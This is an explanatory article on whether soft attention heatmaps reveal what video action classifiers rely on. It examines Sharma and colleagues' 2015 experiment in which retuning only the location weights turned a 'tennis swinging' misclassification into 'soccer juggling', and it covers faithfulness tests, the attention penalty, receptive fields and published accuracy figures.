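# Do soft attention maps show what a video classifier relies on? The test of changing only where the model looks

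## Video classifiers, attention heatmaps and what it means to rely on a region

A video classifier is a program that labels the action in a short clip, for example as "cycling" or "diving". Some classifiers give each region of a frame a weight before they produce a label, and a researcher can draw these weights over the frame as a heatmap, bright where the weight is high. Sharma, Kiros and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Action Recognition Using Visual Attention*, ran such a classifier on a clip of a person juggling a soccer ball. The bright areas lay on the white boundary lines of the field, and the classifier labelled the clip "tennis swinging".

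The heatmap shows where the classifier put its attention weight, but not what it would have answered on a field without lines. The white lines may explain the mistake, since tennis courts have them too, but the heatmap can't establish that they caused it.

What a classifier relies on matters whenever people act on its output. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) mentions assistive robots in homes and surgical video analysis, and points out that high accuracy on a test set does not show why a model gave a particular answer. A classifier that recognised tennis by the court's white lines would score well on a test set full of tennis courts but fail on a soccer field, which also has white lines.

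### From frames to a label

A computer stores a clip as a stack of still images, each a grid of pixel colours. The classifier gives every label on a fixed list a score for the clip, and its answer is the label with the highest score. The soccer clip comes from UCF-11, a collection of 1,600 videos with eleven labels, among them soccer juggling, tennis swinging, volleyball spiking and walking with a dog. The answer "tennis swinging" therefore means only that this label scored above the other ten. The model learns to score clips from examples rather than from hand-written rules. During training it processes clips whose labels are known, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until the right labels tend to score highest.

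The early stages of such a model are often a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across the image. The first layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers detect more complex shapes. The network outputs a coarse grid. In the model of Sharma and colleagues, each frame becomes a seven-by-seven grid, and each cell holds a feature vector, a list of 1,024 numbers summarising what the detectors found in that part of the frame. A "region" in the heatmap is one of these 49 cells. Regions do not follow the outlines of objects, and neighbouring regions overlap, so a bright patch over a white line may also carry information about the foot next to it.

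A single frame often isn't enough to identify the action. The 2015 model passes the frames in order through a recurrent network, in which the result at one frame becomes part of the input at the next. The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which also carries a list of numbers, its memory, from frame to frame. At each frame, gates with learned parameters control how much of the old memory to erase, how much of the new frame to write in and how much of the result to pass on. After ten frames, the memory is a running summary, far smaller than the frames, that retains whatever helped with the labels during training. The memory also determines where the attention goes in the next frame.

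The LSTM takes in one feature vector per frame, but the grid supplies 49, so the model has to reduce them to one. Plain averaging would count a patch of sky as much as the ball. Soft attention gives each region a weight, with the weights summing to one, and passes the weighted average of the regions' features to the LSTM. Hard attention chooses one or a few regions and passes on only those. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) used both in a system that writes captions for photographs. Its soft version uses the weights as proportions for blending the regions, and its hard version uses the same weights as the probability of picking each region.

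The difference between soft and hard attention affects both training and how to read the heatmap. Soft attention blends regions, and the blend changes smoothly with the weights, so the usual training method can work out directly which way to adjust them. Hard attention jumps from one region to another, so training has to sample many picks and reinforce those that led to good answers. Under soft attention, a region with a weight of 0.01 still enters the average and can affect the answer if its features are distinctive enough. Hard attention completely blocks the features of unchosen regions for that frame.

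Both teams presented the attention weights as a way to interpret the model. Xu and colleagues listed the ability to visualise what the model "sees" as an advantage of attention, and Sharma and colleagues wrote that attention models "add a dimension of interpretability". Sharma and colleagues had appealing examples, with weight on the bicycle in a clip correctly labelled as cycling and on the dogs in a clip of someone walking them. They also had correctly labelled clips in which the background received more weight than the people.

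Video classifiers have since shifted from recurrent networks towards transformers, which compare patches of the video directly with one another. One reason, given in *A Universal Action Space for General Behavior Analysis* (2026), is that step-by-step processing is hard to run in parallel and so hard to scale. Transformers now outperform convolutional networks on the standard video benchmarks, according to *Two-Stream temporal transformer for video action classification* (2026). Transformers also compute attention weights, which people draw as heatmaps in the same way.

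### Reliance, necessity and sufficiency

A model relies on a region if changing what the region supplies would change the output. Testing this means altering the region and running the model again. In statistics, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) similarly defines a fixed model's reliance on an input variable as the model's error after the variable is scrambled, divided by its ordinary error. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error. The ratio is an average over many cases, but the soccer question concerns one clip, so there we compare the model's answers with and without the lines.

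An attention weight sets a region's share of the average, but the region's effect on the score for "tennis swinging" also depends on its features. A patch of plain grass could take half the weight and do little to raise the score of any particular label, while the ball, with a tenth of the weight, determines which of two labels scores higher.

People nevertheless tend to read a heatmap as the answer to three questions at once: where the weight went, whether the bright region was necessary for the answer, and whether it was sufficient. The map settles only where the weight went. For necessity and sufficiency Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give tests that need nothing but the ability to run the model. A region is necessary if the label changes when one masks the region and keeps the rest. It is sufficient if the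 label stays when one keeps the region and masks everything else. (Their formal definitions also ask for the smallest set of pixels that passes.)

Suppose a home video shows a woman brushing her teeth in front of a bathroom mirror, and a classifier labels it "brushing teeth". The heatmap is brightest on the shower curtain behind her, which has most of the weight. Masking the curtain does not change the label, so the curtain is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, because the label becomes "taking a shower" when only the curtain is shown. Showing only her mouth and the brush gives "brushing teeth", so that region is sufficient. Masking it still does not change the label, because the mirror shows the same brush at the same mouth. The label changes only when both the mouth and the reflection are masked. Someone who masked one region at a time would wrongly conclude that the classifier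 relied on neither.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the same difficulty with the components of language models. If two components do the same job, removing either one has a small effect, which makes it look unimportant, but removing both has a large effect.

Video is full of such duplicates, since neighbouring frames look alike. In *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, Wijayasingha (2026) searched clips for small sets of frames that each preserve a classifier's answer on their own. The method replaces each masked frame with a copy of a nearby kept frame, and a set counts as sufficient if the probability of the predicted label falls by no more than a tenth. On a dataset of everyday hand movements, the search found an average of 3.6 such sets per clip for V-JEPA 2, a recent transformer, with no frames shared between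 sets. On UCF101, a dataset with 101 action labels, most sets consisted of a single frame. The search masks the sets it has already found before looking for another, so if it finds a second set, the first was sufficient but not necessary. These are sets of whole frames, and regions within a frame may not be duplicated to the same degree, but the result shows that duplication like that in the bathroom mirror example is not unusual.

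A region that is sufficient for a label by itself can stop being sufficient when more of the image is restored. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph of a ladybug in which a small set of pixels is enough for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, to label it "ladybug". With a few more pixels from the same photograph, the label changes to a young newt, and with the whole photograph it is "ladybug" again. The model may also have little confidence in the label when it is given only a sufficient set of pixels. In their photograph of a washbasin, its confidence was 0.6 for the full image and 0.04 for the sufficient pixels. Sufficiency for the label alone is therefore a much weaker claim than sufficiency for both the label and the original confidence.

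Even when a region passes both tests, we may not know what information the model took from it. Vasu and colleagues use the example of a kitchen robot whose camera records the action "put-down plate". The classifier might recognise the plate and guess the rest from the context, or it might recognise the downward movement and guess the object. A single heatmap would be bright around the plate in both cases, even though the two classifiers would make different mistakes. The first could mistake a flat lid for a plate, and the second would go wrong when someone lowers a different object.

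### Faithful and plausible explanations

The terms used to judge heatmaps come largely from research on natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often confused: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A heatmap is faithful to the degree that its bright regions match the regions the output depends on.

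The soccer heatmap is a very plausible explanation of the tennis mistake, but it seems plausible because of what people know about tennis courts. The classifier may have relied on something else in the same cells, or on other parts of the frame, which received the remaining weight. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot settle such a case, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject trusting attention weights just because the model uses them in its computation. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more, and think it should be tested like the output of any other method.

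Evidence that an explanation is useful cannot replace such a test, and they illustrate this with an invented system. It highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn which answers to trust and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. A video heatmap could earn trust in the same way if it stayed on people when the classifier was right and moved around the frame when it was wrong.

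Jacovi and Goldberg also describe, without endorsing it, the assumption behind heatmap explanations that parts of the input contribute independently of one another. The toothbrush and its reflection violate this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, because explanations lose information when they simplify, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. By that standard, a single counterexample such as the bathroom clip would count against a heatmap on that clip, but not against heatmaps in general.

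Measuring faithfulness requires a more concrete definition than "how the model actually reached its output". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation's scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model or its input. Validity means that training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. The paper's language model was trained on text with randomly masked words, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data.

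The soccer heatmap does not easily meet either condition. A weight of 0.4 does not correspond to a fixed drop in the score for "tennis swinging", so someone has to supply a prediction to test. A modest one is that masking the lines lowers the score more than masking an equal area of grass. Validity is harder because the classifier was trained on ordinary videos, without grey shapes pasted over the field. If masking the lines changed the answer, the cause might be the missing lines or the unfamiliar grey.

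The choice of filler affects how much the predictions change. When Wijayasingha replaced missing frames in UCF101 clips with zeros, the predicted probabilities moved nearly three times as far from the original, by a standard distance measure, as when he replaced them with a copy of an earlier frame. Vasu and colleagues blur regions instead of blanking them because a blurred clip stays closer to the clips the model was trained on.

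Even careful masking can give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines two widely used scores that correspond to the two masking tests, and shows that they can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. The first score measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls when only the highlighted part remains, and a smaller fall is better. The second, called comprehensiveness, measures how far the probability falls when the highlighted part is removed, and a larger fall is better. In the bathroom clip, a map that highlighted only the woman's mouth would do very well on the first score and badly on comprehensiveness.

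The corresponding tests for the white lines would be to remove them and see whether the model still classified the clip as tennis, and to show them alone and see whether they were enough for that classification. Sharma and colleagues instead left every pixel unchanged and changed only where the model looked.

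## How a soft attention video classifier decides where to look

In Sharma and colleagues' model, soft attention connects a convolutional image network to an LSTM, and the way this connection is calculated limits what the model's heatmaps can mean.

### From a frame to a weighted average

Each frame enters the image network, GoogLeNet, as a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions* to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its last convolutional layer outputs the seven-by-seven grid, with 1,024 numbers per cell. The original GoogLeNet then takes a plain average of the 49 cells, and a final layer turns that average into category scores. Sharma and colleagues kept the network up to the grid and replaced the plain average with a weighted one.

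The weights come from the LSTM, which carries two lists of numbers between frames. The cell state, c, is the store that the gates erase and write to. The hidden state, h, is what the output gate lets through from that store. In the model for UCF-11 each list has 512 numbers. Every grid cell i has its own list of 512 location weights, Wᵢ, which makes 25,088 location weights in all. To score a cell for frame t, the model multiplies its location weights by the hidden state left by the previous frame, number by number, and adds up the products. A function called a softmax then turns the 49 scores into attention weights:

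lₜ(i) = exp(Wᵢ · hₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp(Wⱼ · hₜ₋₁)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. No weight is ever exactly zero. The model's glimpse of the frame is the average of the cells' feature vectors Xₜ(i) under these weights:

xₜ = Σᵢ lₜ(i) Xₜ(i)

Suppose the grid had three cells, and the hidden state and the feature vectors had two numbers each. The hidden state is (2, 1). The location weights are (0, 0) for a cell of plain grass, (0.5, 0) for a cell with a player's legs and a ball, and (0.5, 1) for a cell with a boundary line. The scores are then 0, 1 and 2, their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the attention weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The first feature responds to round objects and the second to white lines. The feature vectors are (0, 0) for the grass cell, (4, 1) for the legs cell and (0, 3) for the line cell. The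 glimpse is therefore (0.98, 2.24), whereas a plain average would be (1.33, 1.33).

A heatmap of this frame would be brightest on the line, but the glimpse's only evidence of a round object comes from the legs cell, which has a quarter of the weight. If the later layers respond strongly to round objects, the legs cell contributes more to the class score than the line does.

The glimpse passes through three stacked LSTM layers. (Sharma and colleagues tried between one and five layers and saw no significant improvement.) The top layer feeds a small network that gives a probability for each label at that frame. The top layer also supplies the hidden state used to compute the next frame's attention weights. The model processes the clip in blocks of 30 frames, averages the probabilities within each block, and then averages across blocks. The blocks start one frame apart, so most frames of a long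 clip belong to 30 blocks. Each block has its own memory and its own attention map for the frame, so a heatmap from one block shows only one of those maps.

### The weights come before the frame

The attention weights for frame t depend on the hidden state after frame t − 1, not on frame t itself, so the model fixes them before it processes the new grid. The map for a frame is in effect a prediction, based on earlier frames, of which grid positions will be useful.

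At 30 frames per second, forecasting where to look is easy because successive frames are almost identical. In a golf clip at that rate, Sharma and colleagues found that the attention stayed on the ball, the club and the golfer. When they sampled the video at six frames per second, the attention stayed on the ball until it disappeared, then moved around the frame. They interpreted this as a possible attempt to track the ball and club. Under their formula, the weights could not respond to the ball's new position until the next frame. The averaging also makes tracking harder. If two cells have equal weights, swapping their contents leaves the glimpse unchanged, so the LSTM gets little direct information about where in the frame a feature was.

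The published heatmaps may not have come from exactly this formula. In the caption model of Xu and colleagues, on which the video model builds, a region's score depends on both its current features and the previous hidden state. The code that Sharma and colleagues released also uses both. In *Location softmax*, a GitHub thread about that code, a user pointed out the mismatch with the paper. The code's author replied that his version was the one in the paper, but the user said the code did not look that way. A comment in the code also describes a single LSTM layer, while the paper reports three, so the released version may differ from the one used for the published results. If the heatmaps did come from code like this, the weights could respond to the current frame. The starting memory and the wide view of each grid cell would complicate the heatmaps in either version.

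### The whole clip enters through the starting memory

An LSTM's memory needs starting values before the first frame. Sharma and colleagues compute an equally weighted average of the feature vectors from all 49 cells in all 30 frames, 1,470 vectors in total. One small network turns this average into the starting cell state c₀, and another turns it into the starting hidden state h₀. Xu and colleagues had initialized their caption model in the same way from a single photograph. This method was meant to make training converge faster.

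This means that the whole clip reaches the classifier whatever the attention does. If the boundary lines of a soccer field received almost no weight in any frame, their features would still be in the starting memory, and so would the features of the grass. Changing the location weights does not remove them. The label probabilities at the first frame depend on a memory that the model has only just filled in this way, and they count as much in the final average as those at the thirtieth. (It also means that the memory does hold a trace of each frame before the model reaches it, though only as a thirtieth of an average.)

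The forget gates could erase most of this information within a few frames, and Sharma and colleagues did not measure how much survives. *Action Recognition Attention* (2019), dtransposed's blog post about re-implementing the model and a later variant, provides some indirect evidence. The variant starts with its memory set to zeros, and the blogger judged that it did fine without the average. This suggests that a model can reach similar accuracy without this route, though a model trained with the route may still use it.

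### What one grid cell covers

The feature vector for each heatmap cell depends on much more of the frame than the 32-by-32-pixel patch the cell appears to stand for. The part of the image that can affect a feature vector is called its receptive field, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a formula for its width. Each layer with a k-by-k detector adds k − 1 steps, and the length of a step in pixels is the product of the strides (step sizes) of all earlier layers. For the widest path through GoogLeNet, the formula gives a receptive field of 715 pixels, more than three times the width of the frame, so even a corner cell's feature vector can depend on the opposite corner.

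Some pixels in a receptive field influence a unit's output more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much the output changes when a single pixel changes slightly. Central pixels can affect the output through many more paths in the network than outer pixels can, so influence falls away from the centre roughly along a bell curve. In a network that labelled street scenes, the theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the area with a noticeable effect was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after.

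GoogLeNet was not among the networks measured, but an area 150 pixels wide would span two thirds of a 224-pixel frame. A cell "on the legs" of a soccer player probably describes mostly the legs, but also the grass around them and, more faintly, a line some distance away, so the classifier would still get information about the field if all the attention were on that cell.

The way people draw heatmaps makes the model's attention look more precise than it is. Xu and colleagues enlarged their grid of weights to the size of the photograph and smoothed it, though they noted that the receptive fields of neighbouring cells overlap heavily. The blogger dtransposed enlarged a seven-by-seven grid to 800 by 800 pixels, smoothed it and kept only the brightest fifth to remove noise. The result looks like a precise outline around an object, but the other four fifths also went into the average.

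### The attention penalty

Training adjusts the model to reduce a single number, the loss, which in this model has three parts:

L = −Σₜ log pₜ + λ Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ lₜ(i))² + γ Σ θ²

The first part falls as the model becomes more confident in the right answer, since pₜ is the probability it gives the correct label at frame t. The middle part is the attention penalty, which Sharma and colleagues took from the caption model. It pushes the total weight that each cell receives over the 30 frames towards one, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last part discourages large parameters θ.

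With 30 frames and 49 cells, the penalty cannot reach zero. A zero penalty would require each cell's weights to total one across the frames, or 49 for all the cells, but the weights within each frame sum to one, so the overall total is only 30. The 49 shortfalls, each equal to one minus a cell's total, therefore always add up to 19. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at 19/49 each. The minimum penalty is 49 × (19/49)² = 361/49, or about 7.4, before multiplication by λ.

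The model reaches this minimum when every cell gets the same total attention, about 0.61, whether the attention is spread evenly in every frame or moves around and covers all the cells equally. Attention fixed on one cell for all 30 frames gives a penalty of 29² + 48 = 889. By comparison, a model that guessed evenly among the eleven labels of UCF-11 would have a label loss of about 72. So even with λ = 1, the penalty strongly discourages keeping attention on one cell, and a map may be spread out because of the penalty rather than anything in the clip.

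Sharma and colleagues tried λ at 0, 1 and 10. With no penalty (λ = 0), the attention tended to settle on a few locations and stay there. At 1 it covered more of the frame, and at 10 it covered all of it, which made the model behave much like one that takes a plain average. Most of their published heatmaps come from models with λ = 0, but the one for the soccer juggling clip uses λ = 1.

### How much the attention helped

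Sharma and colleagues compared the attention model with simpler ones on three datasets. For UCF-11 they trained on 975 videos and tested on 625. HMDB-51 has 51 actions, with 3,570 training and 1,530 test videos in each of its three splits. Hollywood2 has 12 actions, with 823 film clips for training and 884 for testing. Some of its clips show several actions, so they measured performance there by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the model ranks clips that contain an action above clips that don't.

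| Model | UCF-11, accuracy (%) | HMDB-51, accuracy (%) | Hollywood2, mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention, λ = 0 | 84.96 | 41.31 | 43.91 |
| Soft attention, λ = 1 | 83.52 | 40.98 | 43.18 |
| Soft attention, λ = 10 | 81.44 | 39.87 | 42.92 |
| LSTM with average pooling | 82.56 | 40.52 | 43.19 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 81.60 | 37.58 | 43.22 |
| Whole grid, no LSTM | 82.37 | 33.46 | 34.62 |

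The average pooling model gives every cell the same weight. Max pooling takes the highest value of each feature anywhere in the grid. On UCF-11 the best attention model beat average pooling by 2.4 percentage points (531 correct videos against 516). That margin is small, since with 625 test videos the random choice of videos alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points. On the other two datasets the lead was under one point, and with λ = 1 it vanished on Hollywood2. The LSTM's memory seems to have mattered more there, since even the average pooling LSTM was more than eight points ahead of the model without an LSTM.

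In *VideoLSTM Convolves, Attends and Flows for Action Recognition*, Li, Gavves and colleagues (2016) later rebuilt the attention model on a different image network, VGG-16, and found no advantage on ordinary video frames. On UCF101 the attention model scored 77.0%, against 77.5% for a plain LSTM and 77.4% for the image network alone. The comparison is imperfect because the plain LSTM took its features from a later layer. Attention did help when the input was optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. It raised accuracy on flow from 78.3% to 79.5% on UCF101 and from 46.0% to 49.2% on HMDB-51. Li and colleagues suggest that the background is less informative in flow images.

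For most clips in these datasets, a classifier can therefore find the right label without choosing where to look. GoogLeNet's features may make this especially easy, because GoogLeNet was itself trained with a plain average over the same grid. The small gap in accuracy suggests that attention adds little on this task, but it doesn't measure how much a particular trained model relies on the regions it weights highly. The average pooling model learned its own parameters for evenly weighted input, while a model that learned to use selective glimpses might do badly if its weights were made equal.

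The scores are now of historical interest, and they were not the best available even in 2015. Sharma and colleagues list a two-stream network, which processes frames and optical flow separately, at 59.4% on HMDB-51, and a system that added hand-designed motion features and object detectors at 71.3%. *Reasoning About Human Object Interactions Through Dual Attention Networks* (Xiao, 2019) describes two later models: I3D, whose filters extend through time as well as space, and non-local networks, which directly relate distant points in a video. Transformers then overtook the convolutional models.

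### From heatmaps to boxes around the actor

Sharma and colleagues often inferred why the model gave its answer from where its attention fell. In their golf example, the model focuses on the ball, the club and the person, "which allows the model to correctly recognize the activity". They also note that it attends to the trampoline while correctly identifying trampoline jumping, and to the dogs in a clip it labels "walking with a dog". The heatmaps do show high weights in those places, but "allows" is a causal claim, and nobody had tested it by changing what the model received from the club or the dogs. When the background got more weight than the people in a correctly labelled clip, they concluded that the background can be informative too. If attention to the people and attention to the background both count as sensible, almost no map could be evidence against the explanation.

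Others read the maps the same way. The blogger dtransposed wrote that attention lets the network "explain its choice of class". *Interpretable Spatio-temporal Attention for Video Action Recognition* (2018) presents a later attention model as more interpretable and evaluates how well the model locates the regions and frames that distinguish actions.

Li and colleagues put this ability to use in VideoLSTM, a model that keeps the grid layout throughout. It multiplies each cell's features by that cell's attention weight without adding the cells together, and its memory is also a grid. A second recurrent layer takes the optical flow of the current frame and produces the attention weights, so they can follow movement as it happens. To locate an action, Li and colleagues enlarged and smoothed each attention map, kept the areas above a threshold and drew boxes around them. If a frame had several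 boxes, they chose the one that overlapped most with the box in the previous frame. They then smoothed the boxes over time.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 3,207 videos of 24 actions for which people had drawn boxes around the action. VideoLSTM learned only from action labels but was competitive with methods trained on hand-drawn boxes. It beat one of them at two of four required levels of overlap with the drawn boxes. Boxes from their version of the 2015 model found far fewer of the actions. Smoothing over time did not improve those boxes, which suggested to them that the model's attention either stayed still or was spread evenly over people and background.

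This method succeeds at finding people in video without hand-drawn boxes for training, but it is weak evidence about what the classifier relies on. The test compares the map with where human viewers see the action and doesn't check what happens to the label when the region changes. A map that highlighted any moving person would do well on this test even if the classifier based its label on the surroundings.

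Even a faithful map can score badly on this test. Li and colleagues found that some of their boxes landed on the background instead of the person. They expected this because training directs attention to whatever helps separate the classes, such as the running track in long jump videos. If a classifier recognises the long jump by its track, a faithful map would highlight the track and score badly against a box around the athlete. A map that highlighted the athlete would score well and look more convincing, but it wouldn't show what the classifier relies on.

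A model with better-looking attention maps does not always classify videos more accurately. The blogger dtransposed trained two models on HMDB-51, one based on the 2015 model and a variant that kept the grid layout. The blogger thought the variant produced much better heatmaps, but it classified 52.5% of the test videos correctly, against 56.0% for the other model. The difference is 14 of 400 test videos, and each model was run only once.

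## The soccer juggling experiment: changing only where the model looks

Sharma and colleagues' model attended to the white lines of a soccer field and classified the video as "tennis swinging". They wanted to know whether forcing it to look at "the relevant locations" would correct the mistake.

### From "tennis swinging" to "soccer juggling"

The soccer juggling clip came from the UCF-11 test set, so the model had not trained on it. It is one of the 103 test videos misclassified by this version of the model, which has attention penalty λ = 1.

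Sharma and colleagues first replaced the model's learned location weights, which determine where it looks, with random numbers drawn uniformly between the smallest and largest of those weights. The model still answered "tennis swinging", so that answer did not require the exact attention pattern it had learned.

They then adjusted the location weights for this one clip, with every other parameter frozen, until the model classified the clip as "soccer juggling". At that point the attention tended to fall on the player's legs.

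As an algorithm, the experiment runs as follows:

1. Run the trained model on the clip. It answers "tennis swinging".
2. Replace every location weight with a random number from the trained model's range. Run the model again. It still answers "tennis swinging".
3. Compute a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to "soccer juggling".
4. Calculate how a small change in each location weight would affect the loss, and move all the location weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Leave everything else as it was: the image network, the networks that fill the starting memory, the LSTM layers and the layers that produce the label.
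5. Run the model again. If "soccer juggling" now has the highest score, stop and draw the attention map. Otherwise return to step 3.

Every run uses the same pixels, the same 49 feature vectors for each frame, and the same starting memory. Only the proportions in which the model blends the feature vectors can differ between runs.

The stopping rule comes from the caption to the published heatmaps, which describes the last heatmap as the first glimpse that gave the correct label. The loss in step 3 is a reconstruction, because Sharma and colleagues say only that they optimised the weights to find a glimpse that gave the right answer. The obvious choice is the label part of the training loss, with "soccer juggling" as the correct label in all 30 frames.

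If the experiment also kept the attention penalty, that penalty would have discouraged a narrow focus on the legs. Dividing all the attention equally among six cells for 30 frames gives a penalty of 6 × (1 − 5)² + 43 = 139, compared with a minimum of about 7.4.

The paper is also somewhat unclear about which numbers were adjusted. It calls them "the softmax weights, or the location variables", which could mean the location weights or the attention weights. The location weights are the more natural reading, since the random numbers came from a range "in the original model" and the paper contrasts the adjusted numbers with "all the other model parameters". Attention weights aren't parameters, because the model computes them again for every frame.

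The random reset could have produced nearly equal attention across the frame or a strong focus on a few arbitrary cells, depending on the range of the random location weights, which the paper does not give. Suppose the 512 numbers in the hidden state have a typical size of 0.3. With weights between −0.05 and 0.05, a cell whose score is one standard deviation above average gets only about 1.2 times the attention of an average cell, so the glimpse is close to a plain average of the frame. If the range is −0.5 to 0.5, such a cell gets about seven times the attention of an average cell.

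Because the experiment starts from random numbers, it also does not measure how small a change to the trained attention would have corrected the mistake.

### Why the later glimpses shift as well

The model uses the same location weights for all 30 frames, so changing them directly affects the attention in every frame. From the second frame on, the change also has an indirect effect. A different glimpse of frame 1 changes the memory's contents, which help set the attention for frame 2, and the effect carries on from frame to frame through the clip.

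The earlier example with three cells shows how large this effect can be. The hidden state was (2, 1), and the location weights were (0, 0) for the grass, (0.5, 0) for the legs and (0.5, 1) for the line. Changing the weights for the legs to (1, 0) raises the attention on the legs in frame 1 from 0.24 to 0.47 and changes the glimpse from (0.98, 2.24) to (1.87, 1.87). The new glimpse gives stronger evidence of a round object and weaker evidence of a white line.

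We can replace the LSTM with a simple memory that sets the new hidden state halfway between the old one and the glimpse. The hidden state is then (1.49, 1.62) after the original glimpse and (1.94, 1.44) after the new one. If frame 2 looks the same as frame 1, the new location weights give the legs 0.28 of the attention with the first hidden state and 0.36 with the second. The location weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the model took in from frame 1.

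Only the first frame is outside this loop, because its attention depends on the starting memory, which the search cannot change. For every later frame, step 4 has to trace the effect of each location weight through the earlier glimpses and memories. Sharma and colleagues note that the procedure changes only the sequence of glimpses "and not the model itself". The other parameters do stay fixed, but the contents of the memory change at every frame.

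### How much freedom the search had

The search could adjust all 25,088 location weights. These are a small part of the model, whose three LSTM layers alone have about 7.3 million parameters by the paper's equations, but they far outnumber the attention values in one block of 30 frames. Such a block has 30 × 49 = 1,470 values, and only 30 × 48 = 1,440 of them can vary freely because the values in each frame sum to one. The search only had to make one label score higher than the other ten.

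Having more adjustable numbers than attention values does not by itself mean that the search could produce any attention pattern, since the same location weights have to serve all 30 frames. A short argument shows that under the paper's formula it nearly always could:

- Choose any pattern of attention for the 30 frames, provided no weight is exactly zero. Feed the frozen LSTM the glimpses that this pattern gives, and record the 30 hidden states that set the attention, from h₀ to h₂₉.
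- Each cell needs a particular score in each frame. Its 512 location weights therefore have to satisfy 30 equations, one for each hidden state. Thirty equations with 512 unknowns have a solution as long as the hidden states are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
- With those location weights, the model reproduces the whole pattern without further help. The starting state h₀ gives the chosen attention for frame 1, which gives the chosen glimpse and therefore the recorded h₁, and so on to frame 30.

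In principle, adjusting the location weights for one block gives as much control as setting the attention by hand in every frame, but some attention patterns are much harder to reach than others. Neighbouring frames look alike, so their hidden states are probably similar, and a sudden jump of attention between them would take very large location weights. A search that moves in small steps and stops at the first correct answer is unlikely to reach weights that large.

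The argument also assumes that the search used only a few blocks. A 120-frame video contains 91 overlapping blocks with 30 hidden states each, or 2,730 hidden states in all. Each cell has only 512 location weights, which can match arbitrary scores for at most 17 blocks. The search was more constrained if Sharma and colleagues required the right answer for the whole video than if they used a single block.

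### Soccer on a basketball court

Sharma and colleagues also changed the attention by hand in another clip, of people playing soccer on a basketball court. The model had attended mostly to the background, including the court's light blue floor, and answered "diving". When they made it look elsewhere, it answered "volleyball spiking".

Both answers are wrong, since the only soccer label in UCF-11 is "soccer juggling". Neither answer is "basketball shooting", the label a person might guess from the court. The blue floor may have looked like the water in diving clips, but nobody tested that by changing the floor's colour.

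This case used a different trained model, with λ = 0, and involved no search for a chosen label. A person picked the glimpse, and the model's answer changed from one wrong label to another. If the person set the attention for every frame, this also broke the loop between memory and attention, so what the model took from one frame could still affect the label but no longer where the model looked next.

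### What the paper does not report

Sharma and colleagues present the soccer juggling clip as "an example" from a set of experiments on failure cases, so they may have tried others. They do not report the number of clips, whether the search ever failed, or whether the attention ever ended up somewhere less sensible than a player's legs. They also do not say whether they repeated the search on this clip from other random starting points.

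The paper does not give the number or size of the steps, or the probabilities before and after the search. With eleven labels, "soccer juggling" could rank first with a probability just above 9%. Because the search stopped at the first correct answer, the label may have been only slightly more probable than the next one, particularly if the steps were small.

The paper reports no results for other target labels, such as "walking with a dog" or "diving", although the same procedure could have targeted them on the same clip. It also gives no accuracy for the adjusted location weights on other videos, but they were only meant to work for this one.

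The code that Sharma and colleagues released fills few of these gaps. Its training program updates all the model's parameters and has no setting to freeze some of them. The instructions describe a separate notebook only as a sample for drawing visualisations. One function loads a single 30-frame block from a chosen video, which would suit an experiment on one clip, but this is weak evidence of how they ran theirs.

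The paper and the code choose the label for a whole video differently. The paper averages the label probabilities over all the blocks, while the released program for UCF-11 picks a label for each block and takes the most common one. Whether a search succeeds could depend on which rule is used.

Running the experiment on the released code would also change what the search can do. In the paper's formula, each cell has its own location weights, so the search can favour a position in the frame, such as the bottom centre, regardless of what appears there. The code applies the same attention parameters to every cell's current features, so cells with identical features always get equal attention. The search would therefore have to favour features that distinguish the legs from the lines. With the UCF-11 settings, the code has 1,574,913 attention parameters, about 63 times as many as the paper's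 formula.

Sharma's thesis at the University of Toronto, *Action Recognition and Video Description using Visual Attention*, covers the same classifier and adds a model that writes sentences about videos. Its abstract mentions an analysis of how the classifier's attention varies with the scene and the action, but not the soccer clip experiment.

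## What follows from correcting a mistake by moving the attention

The corrected soccer clip suggests a simple explanation: the model answered "tennis swinging" because its attention was on the white lines, and it got the answer right once its attention moved to the player's legs. Written out, the argument has four observations and two conclusions:

1. The classifier stayed the same.
2. Only the glimpses changed.
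3. The answer changed from "tennis swinging" to "soccer juggling".
4. The glimpses that gave the right answer lay mostly on the player's legs.
5. So the model had relied on the white lines when it answered "tennis swinging".
6. So its fault was in where it looked, and not in how it recognised actions.

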